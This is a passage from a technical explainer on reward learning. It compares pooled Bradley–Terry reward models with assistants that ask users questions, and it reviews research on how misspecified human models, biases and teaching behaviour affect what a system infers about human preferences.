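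Shah acknowledges that the paper writes down some mathematics and discusses agents that are optimal for it. If π_H is wrong, an assistant may use its extra freedom to ask questions that aren't worth asking or follow answers it shouldn't.

### A short report or a long one

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. A system writes reports, and 60% of its users want a short one while 40% want a long one. The right length is worth 1 to the user and the wrong length 0. When a user picks between a short and a long sample, the chance of picking long is

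$$P(\text{long} \mid \text{wants long}) = \sigma(\beta + b), \qquad P(\text{long} \mid \text{wants short}) = \sigma(b - \beta)$$

Here β measures reliability, as before, and b is a bias toward long reports. With no bias, a pick matches what the user wants with probability σ(β). Two systems both assume that β is 2 and b is 0:

- A pooled reward model learns from a great many users' picks and always delivers the overall favourite.
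- An assistant knows the 60:40 split, asks each user for one pick at a cost of 0.05, and follows it.

Under its assumptions, the assistant is right to follow the pick. A pick for long raises its belief that the user wants a long report from 40% to 83%, and a pick for short raises its belief that the user wants a short one from 60% to 92%.

The table gives the average value per user. The loss columns show what each design would gain from having the correct β and b. The assistant with the correct values can ask once or not at all.

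| Users' true behaviour | Pooled reward model | Its loss | Assistant | Its loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2, b = 0 (as assumed) | 0.60 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| β = 0.5, b = 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| β = 2, b = 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0 |
| β = 2, b = 3 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.09 |

When the assumptions are true, 42% of all picks are for long reports, so the pooled model delivers short ones and satisfies 60% of users. The assistant satisfies 88%, minus a penalty for asking.

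At a β of 0.5, users are much less reliable than either system assumes. Long's share of picks rises to 48%, but short is still the favourite, as it would be for any β above zero, so the pooled model loses nothing. The assistant gets the right answer from only 62% of users, and after the penalty for asking, it scores lower than if it had given everyone a short report. With the correct β, it would not have asked. The error has to be fairly large to matter, though. If β were 1, half the assumed value, the assistant would score 0.68 and asking would still be the best choice. Asking stops being worthwhile when β falls below about 0.62.

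The loss is small here mainly because the penalty for asking is small. If the penalty were 0.25, an assistant that assumed a β of 2 would still ask, and would calculate an expected reward of 0.63. If the users' β were actually 0.5, the expected reward would be 0.37.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* found something similar in simulation. Assistants with a correct model of how the person learns improved results for most of the learners tested, but those that assumed the person already knew the best option and only sometimes failed to choose it could leave the person worse off than with no help.

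Bias affects the pooled model first. At a b of 1, 54% of picks are for long reports, so the pooled model switches to long reports for everyone and its value falls to 0.40. The switch happens at a b of about 0.67. The assistant also gets worse, because 27% of the users who want a short report now pick a long one. Its wrong model doesn't cause this loss, since an assistant that knew about the bias would still ask once and follow the pick.

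When b is 3, the wrong model does make the assistant perform worse. Of the users who want a short report, 73% pick a long one, and the assistant wrongly infers that they want a long one. With the correct b, it would calculate that even a user who picks a long report is slightly more likely to want a short one, so it would give everyone a short report without asking.

Asking for more picks makes this worse. If each user gives ten picks with independent errors, and we ignore the cost of asking, an assistant that assumes no bias satisfies 46% of users, down from 56% with one pick. As the picks accumulate, it infers that nearly every user wants a long report, and the share it satisfies approaches 40%. An assistant that knows the bias would satisfy about 95% with the same ten picks. Users who want a long report almost never pick a short one, so a single pick for short is strong evidence that the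 user wants a short report.

### How much of the gap comes from pooling

The comparison so far varies two things at once. The assistant learns while helping, and it learns about one person, whereas the reward model averages over everybody.

To separate them, fit a reward model to a single user's pick. There are two possible reward functions, one that gives 1 to a long report and 0 to a short one, and one that does the reverse. With the same 60:40 starting belief and a β of 2, the Bradley–Terry formula gives

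$$P(\text{wants long} \mid \text{picks long}) = \frac{0.4\,\sigma(2)}{0.4\,\sigma(2) + 0.6\,\sigma(-2)} = 0.83$$

This is the same calculation the assistant makes, so the personal reward model chooses as the assistant does in every row. If we also subtract 0.05 for the label, it gets the same value. When both systems are set to collect exactly one pick, the difference between their choices comes entirely from pooling.

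Combining learning with acting starts to matter when the system can decide whether to ask. If a question carried a penalty of 0.30, an assistant with the correct model would skip it and get 0.60, while a reward learner that always collects a label before acting would get 0.58.

The assistant also has an advantage in this example because it is given the true 60:40 split. A real assistant would probably have to estimate the split from earlier users' picks, using the same wrong human model. At a b of 1, it would estimate that 56% of users want a long report. This error is harmless, because the assistant would still ask each user and follow their pick. At a b of 3, its estimate would be 94%. A user's pick for short would then raise its estimated probability that they want a short report to only 32%. Since asking would not change its choice, it would give everyone a long report without asking.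 The pooled model also gives everyone a long report, so both get 0.40.

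## How errors in a human model become errors in the inferred reward

Reward models and assistants both infer what people want from what they do. In the example of short and long reports, both systems used the same formula for this inference, and a large error in β or b could make the result wrong. Ideally, a small error in the human model would always lead to a small error in the inferred reward.

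*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that a small error in the human model can cause a large error in the inferred reward, though only in contrived cases. Hong et al. study systems that pick the reward parameters θ under which the assumed human model makes the observed behaviour most likely, as Bradley–Terry training does. With enough evidence, an assistant's belief usually settles on the same θ. They measure the error in the human model by the KL divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the assumed ones, and the error in the reward by the squared distance between the true parameters θ* and the inferred parameters θ̃.

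### A tiny model error with a large effect

Their instability theorem covers tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. Take any assumed human model, any dataset and any small number ε. There is then a possible person whose behaviour stays within a KL divergence of ε from the model in every situation, but whose true θ* is so far from the inferred one that

$$\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 > \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\theta, \theta'} \|\theta - \theta'\|^2$$

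This claim is slightly too strong. If θ lies between 0 and 1 and the system infers 0.5, the true value can't be more than 0.5 away, so the squared error is at most a quarter of the maximum. The construction guarantees an unsquared error of at least half the largest possible distance.

In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, preferring small numbers when θ is near 0 and large ones when it is near 1. The robot assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational, which is accurate except when θ is below 0.001. The person is then about a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number in a tiny window around one large number, say 0.99. If the robot sees the person pick 0.99, it infers that θ is near 1 when it may be near 0. If the window is a trillionth wide, such a person picks a number in it only about 6 times in 10,000, and the KL divergence between the person's actual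 choices and the model's predictions is about 0.01.

Hong and colleagues doubt that this happens in practice, because the person's quirk has to coincide with exactly the actions in the dataset. The theorem requires each observed action to be the person's single most likely one, but the person in the example chooses from a continuous scale and would nearly always have picked some other number. Each further observation makes such a dataset less probable.

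A labeler choosing between two drafts has only two options, so there is no continuous range of actions that could contain such a window. If the real probability of picking the warm draft is close to the assumed one for every pair, the observed labels will be close to what the model predicts. The inferred reward can still be far off if large changes in the reward change the labels only slightly.

### When the error stays in proportion

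The stability theorem assumes that both the real and the assumed policy are strongly log-concave in θ. This means that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against θ, bends downward everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c. The expected squared error is then limited by the average KL divergence over the situations the person gets into:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\big)\big]$$

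Here π* is the person's real policy and π̃ the assumed one. With unlimited data, the bound follows in two steps. Let L(θ) be the average negative log-probability that the assumed model gives to the person's actions. Since θ̃ minimises L, the curvature forces L to rise by at least (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ*‖² between θ̃ and θ*. But the rise can't exceed the KL divergence, because no model predicts a person better than the person's own probabilities do. So

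$$\frac{c}{2}\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; L(\theta^*) - L(\tilde\theta) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{s}[\mathrm{KL}]$$

This argument requires only the assumed model to be log-concave. The published proof also covers limited data, but it drops a term by treating it as a KL divergence, which it isn't in general. The result is therefore better supported for unlimited data.

The theorem also assumes that the reward is identifiable, meaning that only one θ fits the person's behaviour best. Bradley–Terry scores are identifiable only after someone fixes their arbitrary zero point. Hong and colleagues treat identifiability as a separate problem.

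The analysis bounds the error in the inferred reward's parameters, not the loss in performance, because the loss can't be bounded without knowing the environment where the system will use the reward. A robot that undervalues an unbroken cup by one cent does little harm in a kitchen, but it could do a lot in a warehouse that ships a million cups.

Log-concavity can fail in very simple tasks. Hong and colleagues describe a grid of nine squares in which moving up from the centre is the best action when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. A person who moves up could therefore have a low θ or a high one. Log-concavity rules this out because it implies that an action that has become less attractive as θ rises cannot become more attractive again.

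The condition is easier to meet for comparisons than for actions in a longer task. If the reward is linear in θ, the log-probability of a Bradley–Terry choice is concave in θ. An assistant watching someone partway through a task has to value each action by the best plan that could follow it, and the best plan changes with θ. People with opposite goals often start with the same step, as in the grid.

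### The bound for a single comparison

Hong and colleagues don't apply their bound to Bradley–Terry, but the calculation is short. Suppose the reward is θ times one feature and the two drafts differ by one unit of that feature, so the gap between their scores is θ. The curvature of the log-probability is then σ(θ)(1 − σ(θ)). The last column of the table shows how far the fitted gap moves if the share of labelers who pick the better draft is one percentage point lower than Bradley–Terry predicts. At a gap of 0, the drafts are equally good, so the share is of labelers who pick one particular draft.

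| True gap | Predicted share | Curvature | 2/c | Change in fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.25 | 8 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.105 | 19 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | about 300 | 0.92 |

The same error in the human model shifts the fitted reward gap 23 times as far when the gap is 5 as when it is 0. When nearly everyone agrees, the few dissenting labels determine the size of the fitted gap, so a slight error in the assumed rate of human mistakes will distort it. The bound uses the smallest curvature over the whole range of possible rewards, so if gaps can run from 0 to 5, the factor is about 300 for all of them.

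An error in the inferred reward that is small in proportion to the error in the human model can still contain the labelers' whole bias. Suppose labelers place no value on length but favour longer drafts by 0.5 points per hundred words. If they compare drafts that differ only in length, by a hundred words, the fitted value of length is 0.5 and the squared error is 0.25, just under the bound of 0.26. The squared error and the bound both assume unlimited data.

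### Tests with simulated and real people

Hong and colleagues also derive limits on the KL divergence for particular biases. If a person discounts the future by γ* and the model assumes γ̃, the KL divergence is at most

$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*|$$

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max the largest reward. This limit can be far too loose to use. With five actions, a largest reward of 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.90, it comes to 1,200. In their own gridworlds θ lies between 1 and 4, so the squared error could never exceed 9 anyway. The experiments therefore give a better idea of how much harm ordinary biases do.

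The gridworlds were three maps of 8 by 4 squares. The player earned θ for reaching the goal, 1 for stopping at a nearer waypoint and nothing for landing in the lava. The true value of θ was 3, and moves went astray 30% of the time. One simulated player underestimated that risk and headed for the goal too readily. Another was short-sighted and settled for the waypoint. The system modelled neither bias and searched 64 values of θ for the best one. In all three maps, a small KL divergence went with a small reward error, and the error grew less than proportionally as the divergence increased.

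The pattern was the same in the second task, a version of the video game Lunar Lander in which θ is the position of the landing pad. The simulated pilots either misjudged how much acceleration their thrusters gave or had not finished learning to fly. The system chose among 32 positions using 10,000 observations, and the researchers repeated this with ten separate samples.

In the last test, ten people flew the lander, and Hong and colleagues trained one policy to imitate all of them. These pilots tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. The researchers then mixed the imitation policy into a near-optimal pilot model in increasing proportions. As the assumed model came closer to the imitation policy, the error in the inferred position fell.

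The reward error had to be small at the end of the series, because the last assumed model was the imitation policy itself. The informative result is that no sudden large error appeared along the way. But the test followed only one straight path, from a near-optimal pilot to one average human pilot, with a single unknown number to infer. Engineers who improve a human model usually fix one bias and leave others. A lower KL divergence then lowers the upper bound on the reward error, but the error itself may not fall.

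### Which errors leave the best action unchanged

Squared error is a questionable measure of harm. In the table above, the fitted gap falls from 5 to about 4.08, but the better draft still gets the higher score. If the true gap is 0.02, the same one-percentage-point shift in the labels makes the fitted gap −0.02, which puts the worse draft first, although the squared error is over 500 times smaller.

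Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, make this objection to Hong and colleagues' analysis. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from a person's behaviour in a multi-step task. To measure the distance between two rewards, Skalse and Abate first remove every difference that doesn't affect how the rewards rank policies, including differences of scale, and then compare what is left. The distance runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way. The change from 5 to 4.08 has a distance of 0, and the change from 0.02 to −0.02 has a distance of 1.

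Their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), works out which errors do no harm at all by this standard. It assumes that the system has seen enough to know the person's policy exactly. Write Q*(s, a) for the total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. A system that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers a reward with the right optimal policies exactly when the person sometimes takes every action and, in every state,

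$$\arg\max_a \pi(a \mid s) = \arg\max_a Q^*(s, a)$$

The person must take the best action more often than any other, but can otherwise be irrational in any way. Someone who takes the best of three routes 40% of the time, the worst 35% and the middle one 25% meets this condition, although the system will get the order of the other two routes wrong. To rank all policies correctly, the system can be wrong only about β. A system that assumes perfect rationality tolerates no error in its model of the person.

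A person who makes random slips still meets this condition, but a strong enough habit breaks it. The condition applies to one person, and a pool of labelers can break it even when none of them makes a mistake, as the Borda result showed.

A tolerable error in this sense can still matter to an assistant, because a wrong β can change whether it asks or acts.

Skalse and Abate also show that the standard models aren't robust to a wrong discount factor. Suppose a snack now is worth 1 to someone and a meal two steps later is worth 4. With a discount factor of 0.9, the meal is worth 3.24 now, so it is the better choice. But the person is short-sighted and acts on a factor of 0.5. This makes the meal worth exactly 1 now, so they pick each option half the time. A system that assumes a factor of 0.9 infers that the meal is worth 1.23, because that value would make someone with that factor indifferent.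 It then has no reason to prefer the meal, even though it plans with the right discount factor.

Skalse and Abate find this result surprising because researchers usually choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. A wrong model of how actions change the world causes the same problem. The 2022 analysis covers only whether the optimal policies are exactly right, so it cannot distinguish a slight error from a severe one. The 2024 analysis uses distances to make that distinction, and they conclude from it that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the reward.

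This result is compatible with Hong and colleagues' more optimistic one because the two address different questions. Skalse and Abate want a guarantee that covers every reward a person might have, while Hong and colleagues show that a few natural biases did little damage in tasks with one unknown number. A reward for a chatbot or a household robot has far more unknowns, so the experiments are weak evidence about those cases. A longer treatment, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), puts misspecification and ambiguity into one framework, which can also cover other kinds of reward learning.

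### When irrational people are easier to read

A departure from rationality can also be a source of information, if the system knows about it. *Human irrationality* shows this with a simulated driver who wants to keep up speed while merging into the right lane, where there are two slower cars. The observer has to infer which of four weights the driver puts on speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the two cars whatever the weight, so the observer learns almost nothing from the manoeuvre. A driver who plans only three or five steps ahead behaves differently when the weight is high, going off the road to overtake the front car.

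*Human irrationality* reports how well an observer who knows the driver's planning horizon can infer the reward. It scores the observer by log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the true reward weight. Guessing uniformly among the four weights gives a log loss of 1.386.

| Planning horizon | Log loss | Similarity of inferred and true reward | Return from acting on the inferred reward |
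|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 steps | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 steps | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The last two columns come from a second inference method. A similarity of 1 means the two rewards point in the same direction, and a return of 1 is the best possible. The most far-sighted driver is the hardest to learn from on every measure.

The same thing happened in 20 small random environments with eight simulated kinds of irrationality, including over-optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. All but one had some setting that let an informed observer infer the reward better from an irrational person than from a perfectly rational one. The exception was a bias in how people perceive gains and losses.

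Boltzmann noise is one of the kinds of noise that help reward inference. If one option is worth θ more than another and θ is positive, a perfectly rational person always picks it, so their choices don't show how large θ is. A Boltzmann-rational person picks it with probability σ(βθ), so we can infer θ from how often they pick it. Bradley–Terry training depends on this noise to learn how much better one draft is than another.

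The benefit disappears if the observer has the wrong model. When the observer assumed Boltzmann rationality with a β of 10 by default, inference got much worse, and the drop was far larger than the differences between types of irrationality. In some cases the observer would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its starting belief. This can happen because a wrong model can make the observer confident in the wrong reward. With four equally likely rewards, the starting belief gives the true one a probability of 25%. If a misread action lowers that to 1%, the log loss rises from 1.39 to 4.61.

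One test map has a reward at the top and another at the bottom. A person who looks at most four steps ahead sees only the bottom reward and walks there. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the top reward can't be much larger than the bottom one, but the person never considered the top reward.

In many cases, an observer who assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. Mistaking a fixed horizon for a steep discount, or the reverse, also did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness altogether. But the observer needs a precise model of an irrationality to get the full benefit of it. These results are encouraging for assistants with richer human models, though all the people in the experiments were simulated.

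### Options the person never had

A system can have the right choice formula but apply it to the wrong options, as with the shopper who overlooked the cheaper peanuts. Freedman and colleagues measured how much harm such errors did in four simulated 20-by-20 grids with patches of lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best path from their own set of options. The robot assumed a different set when it inferred the reward from that path, and then planned its own route.

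The table gives the mean regret over 24 trials of each kind. Regret is how much worse the robot did than one that knew the person's real options, so a negative figure means the error helped.

| Robot's assumed set, compared with the person's | Was the best option open to the person? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Yes | 0.04 |
| Larger | Yes | −0.04 |
| Partly overlapping | Yes | −0.001 |
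| Larger | No | 0.228 |
| Partly overlapping | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most errors didn't change the robot's route. The average in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, the worst at 24.7.

An example with invented numbers shows how a robot can reach the nearly reversed belief behind such disasters. The robot starts out thinking a person is equally likely to like or dislike lava, with each square worth plus or minus 1 to them. The person can take a path with 3 squares of lava or one with 4, and takes the path with 3. If β is 1, a robot that knows both options becomes 73% confident that the person dislikes lava. If the robot instead thinks the options were paths with 3, 1 and 0 squares, the person seems to have chosen the most lava available, and the robot ends up only 4% confident that they dislike it.

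The robot's set left out the only path worse than the chosen one. A set with all the person's real options would have included that path and made the error smaller. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest erring toward a set that is too large. The fourth row of the table shows that this still causes errors when people overlook their best option.

Another test used a more natural mistake. People may take the word "goal" to mean the place where they should stop, and so consider only paths that end there. The robot treats the goal as one feature among several, so it thinks the person could also have chosen a path that avoids the lava and never reaches the goal. In the trial, every path to the goal crossed lava, so the robot inferred from the person's choice that lava was less bad than it was. This wrong assumption about the meaning of "goal" led to a regret of 0.666.

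### Whether behaviour can separate values from biases

All of this assumes there is a correct human model for the system to approach. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that the system cannot learn both this model and the reward from behaviour without further assumptions, even if it knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

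They split a person into a reward R and a planner p, which turns rewards into policies and contains all the person's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the policy π = p(R). For any policy and any reward at all, some planner connects the two. A person's behaviour is compatible with each of these descriptions, for example:

- They want nothing, and their planner produces this behaviour whatever the reward.
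- They want to do exactly what they do at every moment, and they are perfectly rational.
- They want the opposite of what we would naturally suppose, and they always act against their own interests.

The third description also works for Bradley–Terry. Reversing the sign of β and of every reward leaves each choice probability unchanged:

$$\sigma\big(\beta\,[r(A) - r(B)]\big) = \sigma\big((-\beta)\,[(-r(A)) - (-r(B))]\big)$$

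No number of comparisons can show that labelers prefer the drafts they pick. Engineers assume it when they make β positive.

When many explanations fit the data, the usual remedy is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any program that describes a person correctly can compute their policy, and a few extra lines turn that policy into one of the first two descriptions above, so those descriptions are about as short as any can be. Reversing both signs also takes only a few lines, so the opposite reward is about as simple as the true one.

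They expect the true description to be longer, because it has to record which behaviour counts as a mistake and by how much. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was larger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to include such details. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and the formal part depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, a term nobody has defined precisely.

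A preference for simple theories has served physicists well, even though they also split what they observe into two parts, the laws of nature and the initial conditions. One could therefore object that the argument proves too much. But a physicist who only wants predictions can use an odd split, and so could a system built only to predict people. An assistant needs the right split when it has to decide whether to help someone do what they are doing or treat it as a mistake.

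A better reply is that people judge what others want and where they go wrong all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and infer that people share assumptions about values and rationality that they didn't learn from observing behaviour alone. They call these normative assumptions and think a small number might be enough. A modest one is that people usually choose what is better for them. This rules out the reversed reward, but leaves open how much of a preference for long drafts is a bias.

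Experiments can also supply the missing information by fixing the reward in advance. Laidlaw and colleagues could fit models of how Minecraft players behave because each player was given a house to build, so θ was known and the rest of the recorded behavior could be attributed to the planner. The same method would work for modeling a labeler's habits in reward learning, using drafts whose quality is settled beforehand. It gives no direct evidence about preferences that nobody can assign, such as how much privacy someone would give up for convenience. For those, the system has to assume that people make the same kinds of mistakes as they did when building the houses.

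## Whether an assistant should assume that people are teaching it

People may act differently if they know a machine is learning from them. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that watches someone walk to a destination and must infer whether it may walk on the grass. The robot has already learned that it may walk on the pavement.

A literal person does what is best for themselves and ignores the observer. If the grass is fine, the grass and the pavement suit them equally well, so they take the grass half the time. A pedagogic person chooses actions that inform the observer, so they always take the grass when it is fine. If the grass is off limits, both people keep to the pavement.

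Now suppose the robot sees someone on the pavement, having started with a 50% belief that the grass is fine. If it assumes that the person is literal, its belief becomes

$$P(\text{grass is fine} \mid \text{pavement}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 1} = \frac{1}{3}$$

If the robot assumes that the person is pedagogic, its belief drops to zero, because a teacher would have used the grass. A robot that expects teachers (a pedagogic robot) infers too much when the person is literal, and a robot that expects literal people (a literal robot) infers too little when the person is teaching.

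Bradley–Terry reward learning takes labelers' choices literally. Suppose a labeler wants to stop a chatbot from gushing, and so picks the blunter of two drafts even though it is slightly worse. Reward learning treats that choice as evidence that the blunt draft is better.

### Why the best pair of policies includes a teacher

In the paperclips-and-staples game from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot can make 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. A literal person makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects literal behaviour infers only that staples are worth more than paperclips, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, their own items are worth 0.02 less, at 1.00, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, a gain of 4.1.

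The person does best by making one of each whenever a paperclip is worth between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55), but a literal person does so only at exactly 0.5. The person therefore does not act literally in the best pair of policies. If engineers solve the game for both players and install the robot's policy, that policy will assume that people are teaching it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that teach well, even if those demonstrations earn somewhat less reward. They also simulated such users in a navigation task with a robot that didn't expect to be taught. A guide who wasn't teaching went straight to the place with the highest reward and stayed there. When the guide was teaching, it visited both areas of high reward, and the robot learned the reward function better. Teaching clearly helped the robot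 across 500 random reward functions.

### How much teaching is worth when it happens

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, model a teacher who makes mistakes. The user follows the Boltzmann formula, but the value of an action now depends on the robot's belief b:

$$\pi_H(a^H \mid s, b, a^R; \theta) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; \theta)\big)$$

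Q is the total reward the user and robot can expect together, including the reward from what the robot later does with the information it gains. The robot uses the formula for the user's choices as the likelihood in Bayes' rule. The user's choices and the robot's interpretation of them have to be consistent, because the value of an action depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on the action's value to each kind of user.

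In one example, the user wants soup while the robot believes they want salad, which needs spinach. The user waits for a turn. A robot that assumes the user is teaching it infers that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, so it switches to soup. A literal robot fails to infer the right recipe from the same wait.

With four possible recipes and a β of 5, the teaching user and pedagogic robot cooked the right recipe 97% of the time, compared with 46% for a literal user and literal robot. With perfectly rational users, the figures were 100% and 71%. At a β of 1, they were only 29% and 24%, because a very noisy user can't teach much.

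A user and a robot can communicate with more than one set of signals. Fisac and colleagues imagine a user who presses a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Matching colours is the obvious convention, but swapping them works just as well if both the user and the robot expect it. If the user matches and the robot swaps, the robot brings the wrong object every time.

Such solutions were hard to compute because the imagined coordinator has so many possible rules to choose from. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes the need to try every rule. During planning, the algorithm already has the robot's intended response to each user action, so it can calculate the user's best action for each goal directly. With three recipes, this cut the computing time from 395 seconds to 0.11.

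Fisac and colleagues changed the user and the robot together, so we can't tell from their success rates which change mattered. Malik and colleagues varied them separately in a similar cooking task. The table gives the share of trials in which the pair made the right recipe. "Noisy" users follow the Boltzmann formula.

| Actual user | Robot expects a rational teacher | Robot expects a noisy teacher | Robot expects a rational literal user | Robot expects a noisy literal user |
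|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational teacher | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Noisy teacher | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Rational literal user | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Noisy literal user | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

Most of the gain comes from the user's teaching. A rational teacher gets the right recipe every time, even from a robot that expects a rational literal user, but a robot that expects teaching can't make up for a user who doesn't teach. Teaching also kept its advantage in a larger test that included users who tended to wait too often.

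### Which wrong assumption costs more

Milli and Dragan prove that one of the two mismatches is always at least as bad as the other. Let H₀ be the literal human and R₀ the robot that responds best to H₀. Let H₁ be the pedagogic human, who adapts to R₀, and R₁ the robot that responds best to H₁. If U is the payoff that the human and robot share, then

$$U(H_1,R_1) \;\ge\; U(H_1,R_0) \;\ge\; U(H_0,R_0) \;\ge\; U(H_0,R_1)$$

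The proof takes one line for each inequality:

- U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because R₁ is the best response to H₁ and so does at least as well with H₁ as any other robot.
- U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because H₁ does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ did.
- U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because R₀ is the best response to H₀.

So a literal robot with a teacher never does worse than a pedagogic robot with a literal human. The proof requires that the robot respond optimally to the human it expects, and that the human's next policy do at least as well as the last with the same robot. The human needn't be rational in any other way, and the payoff can be reward or the accuracy of the robot's inference. In Malik and colleagues' table, the robot that expects a rational teacher scores 74% with a rational literal user, and the literal robot scores 70%. The gap is well within the reported uncertainty, and the third inequality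 rules out a real advantage if the literal robot's plan is optimal.

With invented payoffs for the grass example, crossing the grass is worth 1 to the robot's owner if the grass is fine to walk on and −1 if it is off limits. Going round is worth 0, and asking first reduces the payoff by 0.1. After observing someone on the pavement, the literal robot still assigns a one in three chance to the grass being fine, so it asks. The pedagogic robot assigns probability 1 to the grass being off limits, so it goes round.

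| Human | Robot | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 0.50 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0.45 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.425 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 0.25 |

Assuming that a person is teaching gains 0.05 when the assumption is right and loses 0.175 when it is wrong, so the pedagogic robot is the better choice only if more than 78% of people teach. This threshold depends on the payoffs, so the theorem alone doesn't determine which robot to build for a mixed population. The theorem also compares only two exact kinds of human, and real people may match neither.

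### Teaching by real people

Milli and Dragan tested their ranking on data from *Showing versus Doing*, by Ho, Littman and colleagues. Sixty people recruited online moved through a grid of coloured tiles to a goal. Each of three colours was either safe or lost the player 2 points, which gives eight possible reward functions. One group earned a bonus only for their own points. The researchers told the other group that another person would watch their route and apply what it showed to a new grid, and that this learner's points would also count towards their bonus.

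The second group did teach, walking over more of the safe colours and revisiting squares an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 for the first group. Ho and colleagues found that a standard literal algorithm learned the rewards better from these routes.

Milli and Dragan gave the routes to a literal and a pedagogic robot, each of which picked the most probable of the eight reward functions. The pedagogic robot modelled people as maximising their points plus a bonus for every increase in the probability that a literal robot assigned to the correct reward function. This was a leading cognitive model of teaching, and earlier researchers had fitted its parameters to the same data.

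As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with teachers. The pedagogic robot should have done better with people who were instructed to teach, but surprisingly the literal robot did at least as well with them. Its lead was not statistically significant.

One reason is that some people told to teach don't behave as the pedagogic model predicts. The literal model was a better fit for 89.7% of the people playing for themselves, but the pedagogic model was a better fit for only 70.0% of those told to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70% taught and the rest acted literally, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

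Milli and Dragan also tried a model in which each person mixes the two policies from step to step. An even mixture fitted the teachers far better than either pure model, though people varied widely. But a drop of ten points would still have left the pedagogic robot ahead, so real teachers must depart from the model in other ways that Milli and Dragan didn't identify. The teachers may have thought they were teaching another person, who might interpret a detour quite differently from a literal robot.

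A pilot study by Malik and colleagues suggests the opposite. Twelve people cooked with both kinds of robot, and the researchers told them which one, the pedagogic robot, was designed to learn from teaching. The robots did about equally well with two, three or four recipes, but the pedagogic robot did significantly better with five. Ten of the twelve people preferred it. Many said they had behaved much the same with both robots, and one described choosing ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible.

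The pilot was small, most participants had technical backgrounds, and each task lasted only two steps, which left little room to teach in an unexpected way. The participants also knew what the robot expected of them. Ho, Cushman and colleagues write that communicative demonstration depends on a shared understanding between the actor and the observer, and an assistant can't assume this with someone who has just switched it on.

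### Why a better forecast can be a worse guide

Giving the robot a more accurate model of how people teach doesn't always help it infer the reward. When Milli and Dragan gave the pedagogic robot the mixed model, which predicted people much better, its guesses about the reward didn't improve. They also prove that one model can be better than another at predicting actions but worse at inferring goals.

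Their counterexample uses abstract symbols, but it works just as well in a kitchen. A user wants soup or salad and first reaches for bread, a tomato or spinach. There are nine observations. Of the three people who want soup, two reach for bread and one for a tomato. Of the six who want salad, two reach for a tomato and four for spinach. Two human models agree about soup but differ about salad:

| | Bread | Tomato | Spinach |
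|---|---|---|---|
| Wants soup, both models | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Wants salad, model 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Wants salad, model 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 matches the observed shares exactly. It gives the nine actions a probability of (2/3)⁶(1/3)³, four times model 2's (2/3)⁴(1/3)⁵.

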